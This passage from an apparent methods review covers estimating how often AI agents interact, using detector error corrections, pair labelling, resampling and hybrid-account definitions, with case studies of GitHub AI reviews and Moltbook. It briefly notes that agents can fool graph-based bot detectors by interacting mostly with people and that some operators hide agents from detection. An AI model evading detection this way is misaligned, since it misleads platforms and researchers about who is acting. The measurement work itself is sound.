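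The variance formula in Berry and colleagues' 2018 appendix adds separate terms for the three measured shares but leaves out their covariances. The shares can't vary independently, because they must add up to 100%. The omission makes almost no difference in the example above, but with 20% error and a strongly homophilous minority, it would understate the variance by about 15%. Resampling the data avoids this problem.

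### How well the correction works in simulations

Berry and colleagues tested this correction on the same simulated networks as their correction for group sizes. Each network had 10,000 members with eight connections on average. The minority made up a fifth of the members and strongly preferred to connect with one another. The researchers sampled 3,000 members by following connections at random from one member to the next.

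The minority's true score on Coleman's index averaged 0.42. When the classifier mislabeled 20% of each group, the uncorrected score was on average 0.35 too low, so a close-knit minority seemed to mix almost at random. The matrix predicts a similar drop, to about 0.11, if both groups have the same average number of connections.

The correction removed the bias, leaving an average error of 0.005. The corrected scores were much more variable, with a standard deviation of 0.136, so about 95% of them would fall between 0.16 and 0.69. Still, nearly all of them were closer to the truth than even the best uncorrected scores.

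The correction helped less with the share of connections within the minority group. It modestly reduced the typical error when the classifier mislabeled 10% or 20% of each group. At 30%, the uncorrected share was more accurate because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. For homophily, the correction still helped a little at 30%.

Berry and colleagues also tested the correction on real networks. It worked well for gender on the Slovak social network Pokec, where men and women mix almost randomly, even with 30% error. It did worse for age there, where the older group had a homophily score of 0.34. In a network of sexual contacts between escorts and clients, every connection is between a man and a woman, and the error in homophily became quite large when the classifier was poor. A platform where agents never interact with each other would have a similar structure.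 All these tests assume the researcher knows the classifier's error rates exactly, so they understate the uncertainty in a real study.

### AI reviewers on GitHub

Some of the largest counts of AI-to-AI interaction come from GitHub, where coding agents now both propose changes to a project's code, in pull requests, and review them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. Most of the reviews came from the product that had written the code, such as Copilot reviewing Copilot, and 45,269 pull requests (1.6%) had a review from a different product. The rate is therefore more than five times as high if a product reviewing its own work counts as an interaction between two agents.

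The rate also depends on the projects included. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. About 35% had an AI review. In the projects that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, 65% of agent-written pull requests and 49% of human-written ones had an AI review.

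The measured rate depends just as much on the kind of interaction counted. AI reviewers wrote 72% of the review comments on the 33,596 pull requests. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) counted references from other code changes to agent-written pull requests, also in a set of 33,596. Agents made 88 of the 2,010 references, or 4.4%, and people made the rest. Roughly half of the human references came from work done with AI assistance, so the 4.4% depends heavily on how the study classified that work.

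None of these studies corrected its interaction rates with an error matrix. Duma and colleagues instead removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that automated accounts or agents had written, leaving 5,574 for the comparison. They also removed about 1,100 supposedly human comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb count a pull request as agent-written only if its text contains a product's signature or it comes from an account the vendor controls. They describe their counts as lower bounds that miss far more AI authors than AI reviewers, because most AI reviewers post under the vendor's own account while many authoring agents use a person's.

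Other studies suggest that the number of missed authors is large. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by combining several methods. Searching for its account alone found 3.3% of them. A dataset of pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed that they used Claude Code. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined pull requests that configure servers and networks. After they removed ordinary bots, 12.3% of the pull requests that looked human contained commits with traces of an agent. That is roughly 28,000 pull requests, compared with about 11,000 that an agent's account or a signature on the pull request had already identified. On these figures, looking only at the pull request finds fewer than three in ten of those with any trace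 of an agent. (Some of the others may be mainly human work with AI help.)

### What missed authors do to the GitHub figures

Detection error rates differ between authors and reviewers, so a correction needs a separate error matrix for each. It also needs four types of interaction instead of three, because an AI reviewing a person's code is different from a person reviewing an AI's. *Lambda-randomization* (2026), another paper on scrambled survey answers, shows that the combined matrix for two independently scrambled answers is the Kronecker product of the two separate matrices. Each entry in the product is one entry from the first matrix times one from the second. *A Simple Algorithm for Estimating Distribution Parameters from n-Dimensional Randomized Binary Responses* (2018) builds the inverse in the same way from the inverses of the separate matrices, which avoids inverting the larger matrix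 directly.

A hypothetical example shows which figures can remain accurate when a detector misses most agent authors. Suppose agents wrote 4,000 of 10,000 pull requests, and AI reviewers examined 60% of the agent-written pull requests and 40% of the human-written ones. The detector finds 30% of the agent authors and makes no other errors.

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written pull requests with an AI review | 2,400 | 720 |
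| AI review rate, agent-written | 60% | 60% |
| AI review rate, human-written | 40% | 46% |

The count of agent-written pull requests with an AI review is far too low, and the difference between agent and human authors looks smaller than it is because 2,800 agent-written pull requests are counted as human-written. But the AI review rate for agent-written pull requests is correct. By the same reasoning, if Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's method detected 28% of agent authors and nearly all AI reviewers, the true count would be nearly 900,000 instead of 248,641, while the rate would still be 8.8%.

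The rate is correct only if pull requests whose AI authors were missed receive AI reviews as often as those whose AI authors were detected, which is doubtful. Copilot wrote about 70% of the AI-reviewed pull requests in the study, and it is easy to identify because it posts under its own account. Barrak and colleagues also found that, for the same type of change in the same project, maintainers accepted pull requests from openly identified agents 8.4 points less often than human ones, but treated those from hidden agents much like human ones for most types of change.

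Selvanayagam and Ghaleb excluded about 1.7 million pull requests whose only sign of an agent was the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code that holds the change). If agents wrote all of these and none received an AI review, the rate of AI-to-AI interaction would fall from 8.8% to 5.5%.

Missed agent authors distort Duma and colleagues' comparison less. In projects with both human and agent authors, AI reviewers wrote 72.5% of the comments on agent-written pull requests and 55.9% of those on human-written ones, a gap of 16.6 points. Suppose, borrowing Barrak and colleagues' figure, that 12.3% of the comments in the human group were on pull requests by hidden agents, and that AI reviewers wrote 72.5% of those too. The AI share of comments on truly human pull requests would then be 53.6%, and the true gap would be 18.9 points, slightly larger than the measured one.

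## What if the errors at the two ends are related?

The matrix correction for interactions assumes that the detector's errors at the two ends are independent. But people who interact often share a language, a topic or a circle of contacts, so the detector may make the same mistake about both.

If the detector's errors on two people have a correlation of ρ, the chance that it wrongly flags both is

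(1 − Sp)² + ρ·Sp(1 − Sp)

If the detector has a false-positive rate of 3% and its errors are uncorrelated, it wrongly flags both people in 0.09% of human-to-human interactions. With a correlation of 0.2, it wrongly flags both in 0.67%, over seven times as many. When it wrongly flags one person, it also flags the partner 22% of the time instead of 3%. Each person's own chance of a false flag is still 3%, so testing the detector on separate accounts would not reveal the correlation.

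### Detectors that use an account's neighbors

Some detectors create this correlation by using an account's contacts as evidence. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* that graph-based bot detectors describe each account with a list of numbers, then repeatedly update that list using the lists of connected accounts. This makes connected accounts look more alike, so a person who looks like a bot makes their contacts look more like bots too.

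Suppose this gives a correlation of 0.2 between errors on two people, with all other errors independent. On the earlier platform with 100,000 interactions, of which 1% were AI-to-AI, the detector would label 612 human-human interactions as AI-to-AI instead of 82. The matrix correction would then give an AI-to-AI share of 1.7% instead of 1%. Agents would seem to interact with each other 6.8 times as often as expected by chance, when they actually do so 4 times as often.

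On the platform where agents never interact with each other, the corrected AI-to-AI share would be 0.76%, about 300 times the share expected by chance. The correction also puts agents at only 0.5% of endpoints, which is too few for that many AI-to-AI interactions, so the two estimates contradict each other. The first platform's results contain no contradiction that would reveal the problem.

Graph-based detectors are among the most accurate at finding individual bots, but using them partly assumes what a study of interactions is trying to measure. Agents can also exploit these detectors by interacting mostly with real people, which makes the agents look more human. He and colleagues address this by adding a second component that ignores the network. A somewhat less accurate detector that ignores an account's contacts may be better for studying interactions.

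### Shared languages and topics

Errors can also coincide when the detector examines each account separately. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of these human-written passages, and TMR flagged 81.4%. At those rates, if two people wrote to each other in Kazakh, Fakespot would flag both about 6.5% of the time and TMR about 66%, even if the errors were otherwise independent. Shortening the passages to 50 words, closer to the length of a social media reply, raised Fakespot's rate to 87.6%.

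Some of the passages were truncated or read like machine translation. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of them and found only 33 sound. But Fakespot flagged nine of those 33 and TMR flagged 28, so poor passages don't explain the high rates.

A small minority of interactions can produce most of the false AI-to-AI labels. Suppose 5% of human-human interactions are in a language where the detector wrongly flags 36% of people, and the other 95% are in a language where it wrongly flags 1.3%. The overall false-positive rate is then 3%, and the correlation between errors at the two ends is about 0.2. Nearly all the pairs in which the detector flags both people are in the minority language.

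Small differences in error rates between communities matter much less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) compared Reddit posts of equal length and found that a detector flagged 1.7% of posts by likely autistic writers and 1.2% of general posts. If people talked only within their own group, and each group had half of all conversations, the detector would flag both people in a conversation only about 3% more often than if its errors were independent.

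When the relevant language or topic is known, the researcher can correct each group of interactions with its own error matrix and add the corrected counts. This can't remove correlations within a group, such as the clustering of false positives on individual websites that Visokay and colleagues found.

### When behavior depends on the partner

An agent may be easier to recognize when it interacts with another agent. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played a game in which one partner described an abstract figure and the other had to pick it out. Pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6 over the game, while pairs of GPT-5 copies shortened theirs only from 58 to 56. Mixed pairs fell in between.

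People wrote longer descriptions for AI partners than for other people, so a detector that treats long messages as a sign of AI would wrongly flag more of the people who talk to agents. The AI reused wording more after a success than after a failure when its partner was another AI, but showed no clear difference with a human partner. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models playing a game often changed how much they contributed to a common pool when told that they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

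Suppose the detector catches 98% of agents in AI-to-AI interactions and 88% of agents in agent-human ones. Its average sensitivity on the example platform is still 90%, but the matrix correction gives an AI-to-AI share of 1.2% instead of 1%. If the detector caught 70% of agents in AI-to-AI interactions and 95% in agent-human ones, the corrected share would be 0.6%.

### Active accounts

Accounts that post more give a detector more evidence. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on AI-powered Twitter bots. One detector had an AUC of 0.72 on single messages and about 0.97 when it averaged its scores over 20 messages from each account. These bots had openly revealed themselves, so less obvious ones would probably be harder to detect.

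More activity doesn't always improve detection, however. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal (2026) divided Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018 into four groups by number of posts. For a detector based on posting content, the AUC rose from 0.78 in the least active group to 0.91 in the third, then fell to 0.84 in the most active. Researchers should therefore measure how error rates vary with activity.

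Any such variation makes the average sensitivity across accounts the wrong figure for interactions. Suppose a platform has 80 quiet agents with 10 interactions each and 20 busy agents with 1,000 each, and the detector catches 60% of the quiet ones and 95% of the busy ones. It catches 67% of agents on average. But the busy agents account for 96% of the agents' interactions, so the detector recognizes the agent in 94% of them. The correct average weights each agent by its number of interactions, dᵢ:

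Se = Σ dᵢ·Seᵢ / Σ dᵢ

If agents interact with one another in proportion to their activity, the detector identifies both agents in about 88% of AI-to-AI interactions. Squaring the unweighted sensitivity of 67% gives only 45%, so a researcher who divided the observed count by 45% would report nearly twice the true number, even with no false positives. Specificity needs the same weighting, using people's interactions.

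One way to get the weighted rates is to test the detector on accounts drawn in proportion to their activity. A random walk does something similar in a network of connections. Berry and colleagues explain that a walk from each member to a randomly chosen contact visits members in proportion to their number of connections.

### Resampling accounts

If a busy account has 5,000 interactions, mislabeling it changes the type of all 5,000. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, so mislabeling one of them could change the type of about 8% of all comments. A confidence interval calculated as if interactions were independent would be far too narrow.

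*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, with one measurement for every pair of M units. Each measurement is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each of the two units and an effect specific to the pair. If σ_g² is the variance of the unit effects and σ_e² is the variance of the pair effects, the variance of the average measurement is

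4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/[M(M − 1)/2]

The first term shrinks with the number of units, not the number of pairs. For example, 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs. If the two variances are equal, treating those pairs as independent makes the standard error about eight times too small.

Resampling individual interactions has the same problem. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that if every account has 100 interactions, this captures only about 1% of the variance that comes from differences between accounts. The solution is to resample the accounts:

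1. Draw accounts at random from the study's list, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the original.
2. Keep the interactions between the drawn accounts. If one account was drawn twice and the other three times, count each of their interactions six times.
3. Recalculate the measured shares, the error rates and the corrected result.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

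The language-model study tested a version of this procedure in 300 simulations with no true effect. The interval wrongly excluded zero in 3% of them, compared with the intended 5%.

The R package described in *Snowboot* (2019) implements a similar method, but it needs the whole network and is practical only for relatively small networks. *Network Data* (2019) describes an alternative that gives each account a random weight averaging one instead of redrawing the list. No resampling method can make up for having very few important accounts. If four accounts dominate a platform, checking them by hand is better.

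### Predicting individuals or pairs

In simulations published in 2020, Berry and colleagues tested how related errors affect estimates of homophily. They generated networks of 4,000 members in which a few had far more connections than the rest. Each member's group depended partly on their own characteristics and partly on those of their contacts. On average, members of the group being studied had 59% of their contacts within that group.

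The researchers trained models on about 800 labeled members, chosen either individually or by drawing random connections and labeling both ends. The standard model predicted each member's group from that member's characteristics alone. The pair model predicted directly whether both members of a pair belonged to the group. The "ego-alter" model predicted a member's group separately for each of their contacts, using information about both the member and the contact. The table shows errors as a percentage of the true homophily.

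| Model | Bias, random members | Average error, random members | Bias, random connections | Average error, random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, own characteristics only | −17.6% | 17.6% | −7.9% | 7.9% |
| Individuals, plus number of connections | −3.2% | 5.2% | −3.1% | 3.5% |
| Pairs | +0.6% | 5.9% | +0.3% | 3.8% |
| Ego-alter, best version | +0.3% | 4.6% | +1.4% | 2.5% |

The standard models of individuals underestimated homophily by roughly 10% to 20%. The pair model was essentially unbiased but did not have the lowest average error, because its estimates varied more between runs. Labeling random connections gave more accurate results than labeling a similar number of random members.

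In the earlier examples, related errors raised the AI-to-AI share. Here they lowered the estimates because these models output probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If a model gives each of two members a 50% chance of belonging to the group, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both do. The true chance is higher if the two are alike in ways the model doesn't capture.

In another simulation, the bias went the other way, with the standard model overestimating homophily by 9% to 11%. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020) tries to exploit related errors by correcting an account's prediction using known errors at neighboring accounts. This assumes that neighbors have similar errors. *When Is a Graph a Covariance?* (2026) proves that such a correction makes predictions worse on average if the errors are unrelated or tend to have opposite signs.

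Ordinary accuracy measures barely reflect these biases. Among Berry and colleagues' models of individual members, the best AUC was only 0.8% higher than the worst, but the bias fell from 17.6% to 0.8%. The pair model also depends heavily on random sampling. When well-connected pairs were more likely to be labeled, it overestimated homophily by 62%, while the best ego-alter model was off by about 2%.

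### Labeling pairs

The most direct remedy is to check both ends of a sample of interactions, so that the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how the detector's errors are related:

1. Sort all interactions by the detector's labels into AI-to-AI, agent-human and human-human.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Find out whether each endpoint is an agent, without showing reviewers the detector's labels. Different reviewers should check the two ends, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't affect both.
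4. Multiply the share of each true type in each sample by the size of its group and add up the results, as in the stratified estimator for single accounts.

The following table shows a typical result from checking 1,000 pairs on the example platform, where errors on two people have a correlation of 0.2.

| Detector's label | Interactions | Pairs checked | Truly AI-to-AI | Truly agent-human | Truly human-human |
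|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-to-AI | 1,638 | 300 | 148 | 40 | 112 |
| Agent-human | 11,425 | 400 | 6 | 245 | 149 |
| Human-human | 86,937 | 300 | 0 | 3 | 297 |

The estimated number of AI-to-AI interactions is 1,638 × 148/300 + 11,425 × 6/400 = 979, which is close to the true 1,000, while the matrix correction gave 1,700. If few accounts appear in more than one sampled pair, the standard error is about 98, compared with about 310 for checking 1,000 interactions drawn from the whole platform.

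The method needs many more checks when AI-to-AI interactions are rare. If only 100 of the 100,000 interactions were AI-to-AI, about 9% of the interactions labeled AI-to-AI would be labeled correctly, and the same 1,000 checks would give a standard error of about 30. Reducing the standard error to 10, which is the same relative precision as before, would require checking about 5,250 pairs, or up to 10,500 accounts.

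Most of the uncertainty comes from AI-to-AI interactions in which the detector missed at least one agent. Finding just one among the 300 checked pairs labeled human-human would add 293 to the estimate, nearly three times the true total. Even if none were found, there could still be as many as about 870. As with single accounts, checking more of the pairs that scored just below the cutoff can reduce this uncertainty.

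Busy accounts can reduce the work of labeling, because reviewers need to check each account only once, however many sampled pairs it appears in. But those pairs provide less independent information. If one account appears in 100 of the 300 pairs labeled AI-to-AI, a mistake about that account affects a third of the sample.

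## How should accounts run partly by a human and partly by an AI be counted?

The corrections described so far assume that each account belongs to either an agent or a human, but some accounts are hybrids, in which a person takes some actions and an AI takes others. A programmer on GitHub may write some commits and let a coding agent make others under the same name. The owner of a social media agent may leave it running all day but take over when a conversation gets interesting.

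An account that an AI runs 40% of the time has no single true class, so sensitivity and specificity are undefined for it. If a detector flags the account, the flag is a true or false positive depending on how the researcher defines an agent, and more evidence about the account can't determine which.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 8,500 are human, 1,000 are hybrids and 500 are agents. The detector from the earlier examples flags 3% of the humans, 40% of the hybrids and 90% of the agents, or 1,105 accounts in total.

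| Treatment of hybrids | True share of agents | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as agents | 15% | 57% | 97% | 15% |
| Counted as humans | 5% | 90% | 93% | 5% |
| Left out of the detector's test | – | 90% | 97% | 9.3% |

The first two corrected shares are both right, under different definitions. The third matches neither definition, but it is the likeliest result in practice because researchers tend to test detectors on clear-cut cases. If the detector flags a hybrid with probability h, the Rogan-Gladen correction counts each hybrid as

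[h − (1 − Sp)] / J

agents, which here is 0.43. Another detector might be just as good at telling agents from humans but flag 70% of hybrids. It would count each one as 0.77 of an agent and give a corrected share of 12.7%.

Even after a researcher chooses a definition, the detector's sensitivity can vary with the mix of agents and hybrids. If hybrids count as agents, the sensitivity of 57% is an average over 500 agents and 1,000 hybrids. The same detector would have a sensitivity of 82% on a platform with 500 agents and 100 hybrids, so a researcher couldn't reuse the 57% figure there.

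### Counting actions or shares of accounts

The simplest alternative is to report a range, here 5% to 15%. A researcher can also count actions, or estimate what share of each account's actions an AI directs and average those shares. Suppose humans post 10 times a month, hybrids 20 times and agents 100 times, and an AI chooses half of each hybrid's posts.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts run entirely by an AI | 5% |
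| Accounts run at least partly by an AI | 15% |
| AI-directed share of posts, averaged over accounts | 10% |
| AI-directed share of all posts | 39% |

Counting posts avoids having to classify hybrid accounts, but the result depends mostly on the busiest accounts. Each post also provides less evidence for the detector to use than a whole account does. Averaging the AI-directed share over accounts gives each account equal weight, but the estimate for any one account is rough. If a detector with the same error rates labels a hybrid's 20 posts, the corrected share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, even if the errors are independent.

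A single post can also be hybrid. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, point out that an owner's instructions can range from "be helpful" to the exact text, place and time of a post. They argue that nobody can tell from a post alone whether a human directed it, because a private instruction could have produced the same post. The main exception is a post that responds to a surprising event faster than a person could have typed an instruction.

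The argument is convincing for observers who see only what an account does, but researchers who recruit owners and record their instructions can learn more. Classification also depends on how an agent is defined. An AI that follows a general instruction such as "be helpful" still chooses its own actions, so its account needn't count as a hybrid.

### Adding a third class

Researchers can also count hybrids as a separate class. If the detector gives a continuous score, they can add a second cutoff and label the accounts between the two cutoffs as hybrids. The columns below show the true class and the rows show the assigned label.

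| | Truly human | Truly hybrid | Truly agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled human | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Labeled hybrid | 7% | 40% | 8% |
| Labeled agent | 3% | 40% | 90% |

On the example platform, this detector labels 7,860 accounts human, 1,035 hybrid and 1,105 agent. The hybrid count is close to the true 1,000 only by luck, since 595 of the accounts with that label are human. To correct the counts, the researcher solves three equations for the true shares of humans (H), hybrids (Y) and agents (A):

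0.90H + 0.20Y + 0.02A = 0.7860

0.07H + 0.40Y + 0.08A = 0.1035

0.03H + 0.40Y + 0.90A = 0.1105

The solution is 85% humans, 10% hybrids and 5% agents. It is less precise than a count with perfect labels because hybrids resemble both humans and agents. Even if the error rates are known exactly, the standard error of the hybrid share is 0.94 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for perfect labels.

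The correction also assumes that hybrids on the platform resemble those in the detector's test. Suppose the platform's hybrids leave more to the AI, so that the detector labels 60% of them agents, 30% hybrids and 10% humans. The corrected shares are then 8.6% agents and 6.9% hybrids, instead of 5% and 10%. Splitting hybrids into narrower classes would reduce this problem, but each class needs its own reference accounts. Researchers could get these by paying people to share accounts with agents and record who chose each action.

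### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how hard it is to count hybrid accounts without such records. Only agents are supposed to post there, but their owners can tell them what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate agents acting alone from those under human influence.

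OpenClaw, the software that runs many of the agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, originally every four hours or more for Moltbook, to check the site and decide whether to post. Li therefore reasoned that agents acting alone would post regularly, while human instructions would arrive at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap, which is 0 for perfectly regular posting.

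Li collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks and classified accounts with at least five posts.

| Li's label | CoV | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Not classified | – | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

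If each ambiguous or unclassified account could be either autonomous or human-influenced, the autonomous share of all 55,932 accounts could be anywhere from 2.7% to 90%. Even this worst-case range is valid only if the timing labels are correct.

The 15.3% also depends on how Li did the calculation. The first version of Li's paper, dated five days earlier, put 26.5% of accounts in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced group. Desmarais reported those figures in a news article, *AI or human?*. The revision covered more days, required five posts instead of three and left comments out of the calculation. When Li used three-day windows, the autonomous share was 9.2% just before a site shutdown and 47.9% just after it.

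### Automatic schedules that look human

An agent can post irregularly without any human help. The following table applies Li's cutoffs to some invented schedules.

| Schedule | CoV | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent checks every four hours and posts after a random quarter of checks | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| An agent posts every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour outage | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
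| An agent posts every four hours for eight days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| A person tells an agent what to post at about nine every morning | Below 0.1 | Autonomous |

The third and fourth schedules resemble events during Li's study. The site had a long outage, and Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents on 5 February, from checking every four hours to checking every 30 minutes. An agent that followed each instruction in turn and posted after every check could therefore look human-influenced.

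*Form Without Function* also interprets irregular timing in the opposite way. It examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of a 40-day period, and 99 of them were irregular, with rapid bursts of actions separated by long pauses. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The study concluded that software was running these accounts, because no person could act that fast. It included comments, which Li's revision left out, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they show that irregular timing alone is poor evidence of a human.

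One well-known account, eudaemon_0, averaged one comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), 19% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than a second, which strongly suggests automation. Moltbook nevertheless suspended it briefly for failing a test meant to confirm that an AI was in control.

### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence for the timing measure comes from the shutdown, which followed a security breach. Li reports that the site was offline for 44 hours and that all owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were human-influenced according to their timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that accounts run by humans had returned first, as expected.

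This only weakly supports the measure. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner chose the posts. The outage also raises the CoV of accounts that posted both before and after it, and the accounts that returned early may include more of these. The 36.9% seems to come from the first version of the paper, since the revised overall figure is 54.8%. Elsewhere, Li says autonomous agents resumed before human operators and also treats that as support for the measure.

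The dates are also inconsistent. The paper's start and end times are 68 hours apart, not 44. Either way, the site was offline for all of 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day.

Other possible signs of human influence don't clearly support the measure either. In the first version, irregular accounts had more promotional content and were more likely to have owners with no followers on X. In the revision, neither content nor owner characteristics were significantly associated with timing. Li suggests that these signs capture different kinds of human influence, but the result would be the same if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

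Li acknowledges that the study has no accounts whose true status is known. The sensitivity and specificity of the timing measure are therefore unknown and cannot be used to correct the 15.3%.

The paper's best-known claim is that none of Moltbook's viral topics, such as AI consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that started these topics. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

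### Owners and heavy commenters

The security breach also exposed records of who owned the agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Ownership doesn't show that humans chose the posts. A person with 88 agents would struggle to direct each one by hand, but outsiders could have used the exposed keys to post as any of them.

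The average also describes registered agents, most of which probably never posted. *Form Without Function* found only about 121,000 accounts that had posted by early March. The 108,490 profiles it collected had 106,916 different owners. *MoltGraph* (2026) linked 2,328 agents to Moltbook's founder, who had created many of them for maintenance and testing. It linked no more than four agents to anyone else.

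Comments were much more concentrated. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 (32%) of the 405,707 comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one person running a script, though their comments were more varied than usual, which could be a sign of several operators. If a script chose when and where to comment and a language model wrote the text, the accounts don't fit neatly into any of the three classes.

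The 32% may also be too high for the site as a whole. Li collected only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted over the two weeks. If Li collected everything these four accounts wrote, they produced about 3.4% of all comments.

Later papers differ in how much they rely on Li's results. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) treats the 54.8% as established and lists it as a limitation of its own findings. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days, says it cannot tell whether an account is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) notes that some humans may be imitating agents. The more cautious position is better supported, because nobody has tested the timing measure on accounts whose operation is known.

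### Text written partly by an AI

Classifying Moltbook posts by who wrote the text gives a very different result from classifying them by autonomy. In *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, GPTZero's detector labeled 87.3% of the posts AI-written, 5.2% mixed and 6.0% human. The autonomous share could still be low, because an owner can choose the subject and let the AI write the post.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) distinguishes full delegation to an AI from partial mediation, in which a person takes part but an AI influences the response. Both affect surveys, but only full delegation clearly matches the definition of an AI agent.

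Text detectors have a "mixed" label for partial AI use, which can produce many more false positives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two detectors on nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program. They counted an applicant as an AI user if a detector flagged at least one essay. Applications in 2022 were due the day after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all flags that year were probably false.

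| Labels counted as AI use | Applicants flagged, 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" only | 1.4% | 45.1% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" | 4.3% | 62.6% | 71.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.5% | 35.3% | 45.9% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 11.9% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The GPTZero rows include only high-confidence labels. Adding "mixed" labels tripled GPTZero's false-positive rate and raised Pangram's more than twentyfold. Pangram's rate with "mixed" labels included had also nearly doubled from 6.3% in 2020, so it wasn't stable even before ChatGPT.

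False positives explain only part of the difference between the broad and narrow counts. If the 2022 rates still applied in 2025 and Pangram missed nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 58% for the broad definition and 46% for the narrow one. Isley and colleagues couldn't estimate how much AI use the detectors missed. They used only the "AI" labels for their main results, which kept false positives low but excluded partial AI use that the program also prohibited.

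The definition can change the direction of a trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of individual essays that Pangram labeled "AI" rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, while the combined share for "AI" and "mixed" fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Applicants may have moved from partial to full AI writing, or Pangram may have labeled text from newer models differently.

### Two classes with a stated threshold

A study can still use two classes, human and agent, if it states where it draws the line. For example, it could count an account as an agent when an AI chooses at least half of its actions. The usual corrections then work, as long as the accounts used to test the detector include hybrids in about the same proportions as the platform does.

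Using two classes also requires much less data, because the researcher has to estimate only two error rates, compared with six for three classes and twelve for four. In a study of interactions, adding a hybrid class increases the number of possible pairings from three to six, and some of these may be too rare to estimate well.

The main objection to the threshold is that it is often arbitrary. Suppose the AI-directed shares of the 1,000 hybrids on the example platform are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% would then give agent shares of 14%, 10% and 6%. Accounts near the threshold could also change class from month to month because of small changes in behavior.

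A threshold is easier to defend when it follows from the research question. A platform that wants to know how many accounts would keep posting if their owners disappeared can leave out hybrids that act only on instructions. A study of people's unaided opinions has to exclude accounts with much smaller amounts of AI help. When the research question doesn't determine a threshold, reviewers can record the approximate share of each account's activity that AI directs, instead of a yes-or-no label. The researcher can then report the count at several thresholds without labeling the accounts again.

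## What happens to a correction when agents change or evade detection?

A researcher who tracks agents for several years may measure the detector's error rates once and reuse them in each round of data collection. Meanwhile, developers release new agents, some operators try to avoid detection, people change how they write and browse, and vendors update their detectors. Any of these can change the detector's sensitivity or specificity, and if that happens, the old error rates no longer give the right correction.

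### An outdated sensitivity

Suppose the detector's specificity is unchanged but it now misses more agents, so its Youden's J has fallen from J to J′. The flagged share is now (1 − Sp) + J′·π. A researcher who doesn't know this subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by the old J, which gives

π̂ = π × J′/J

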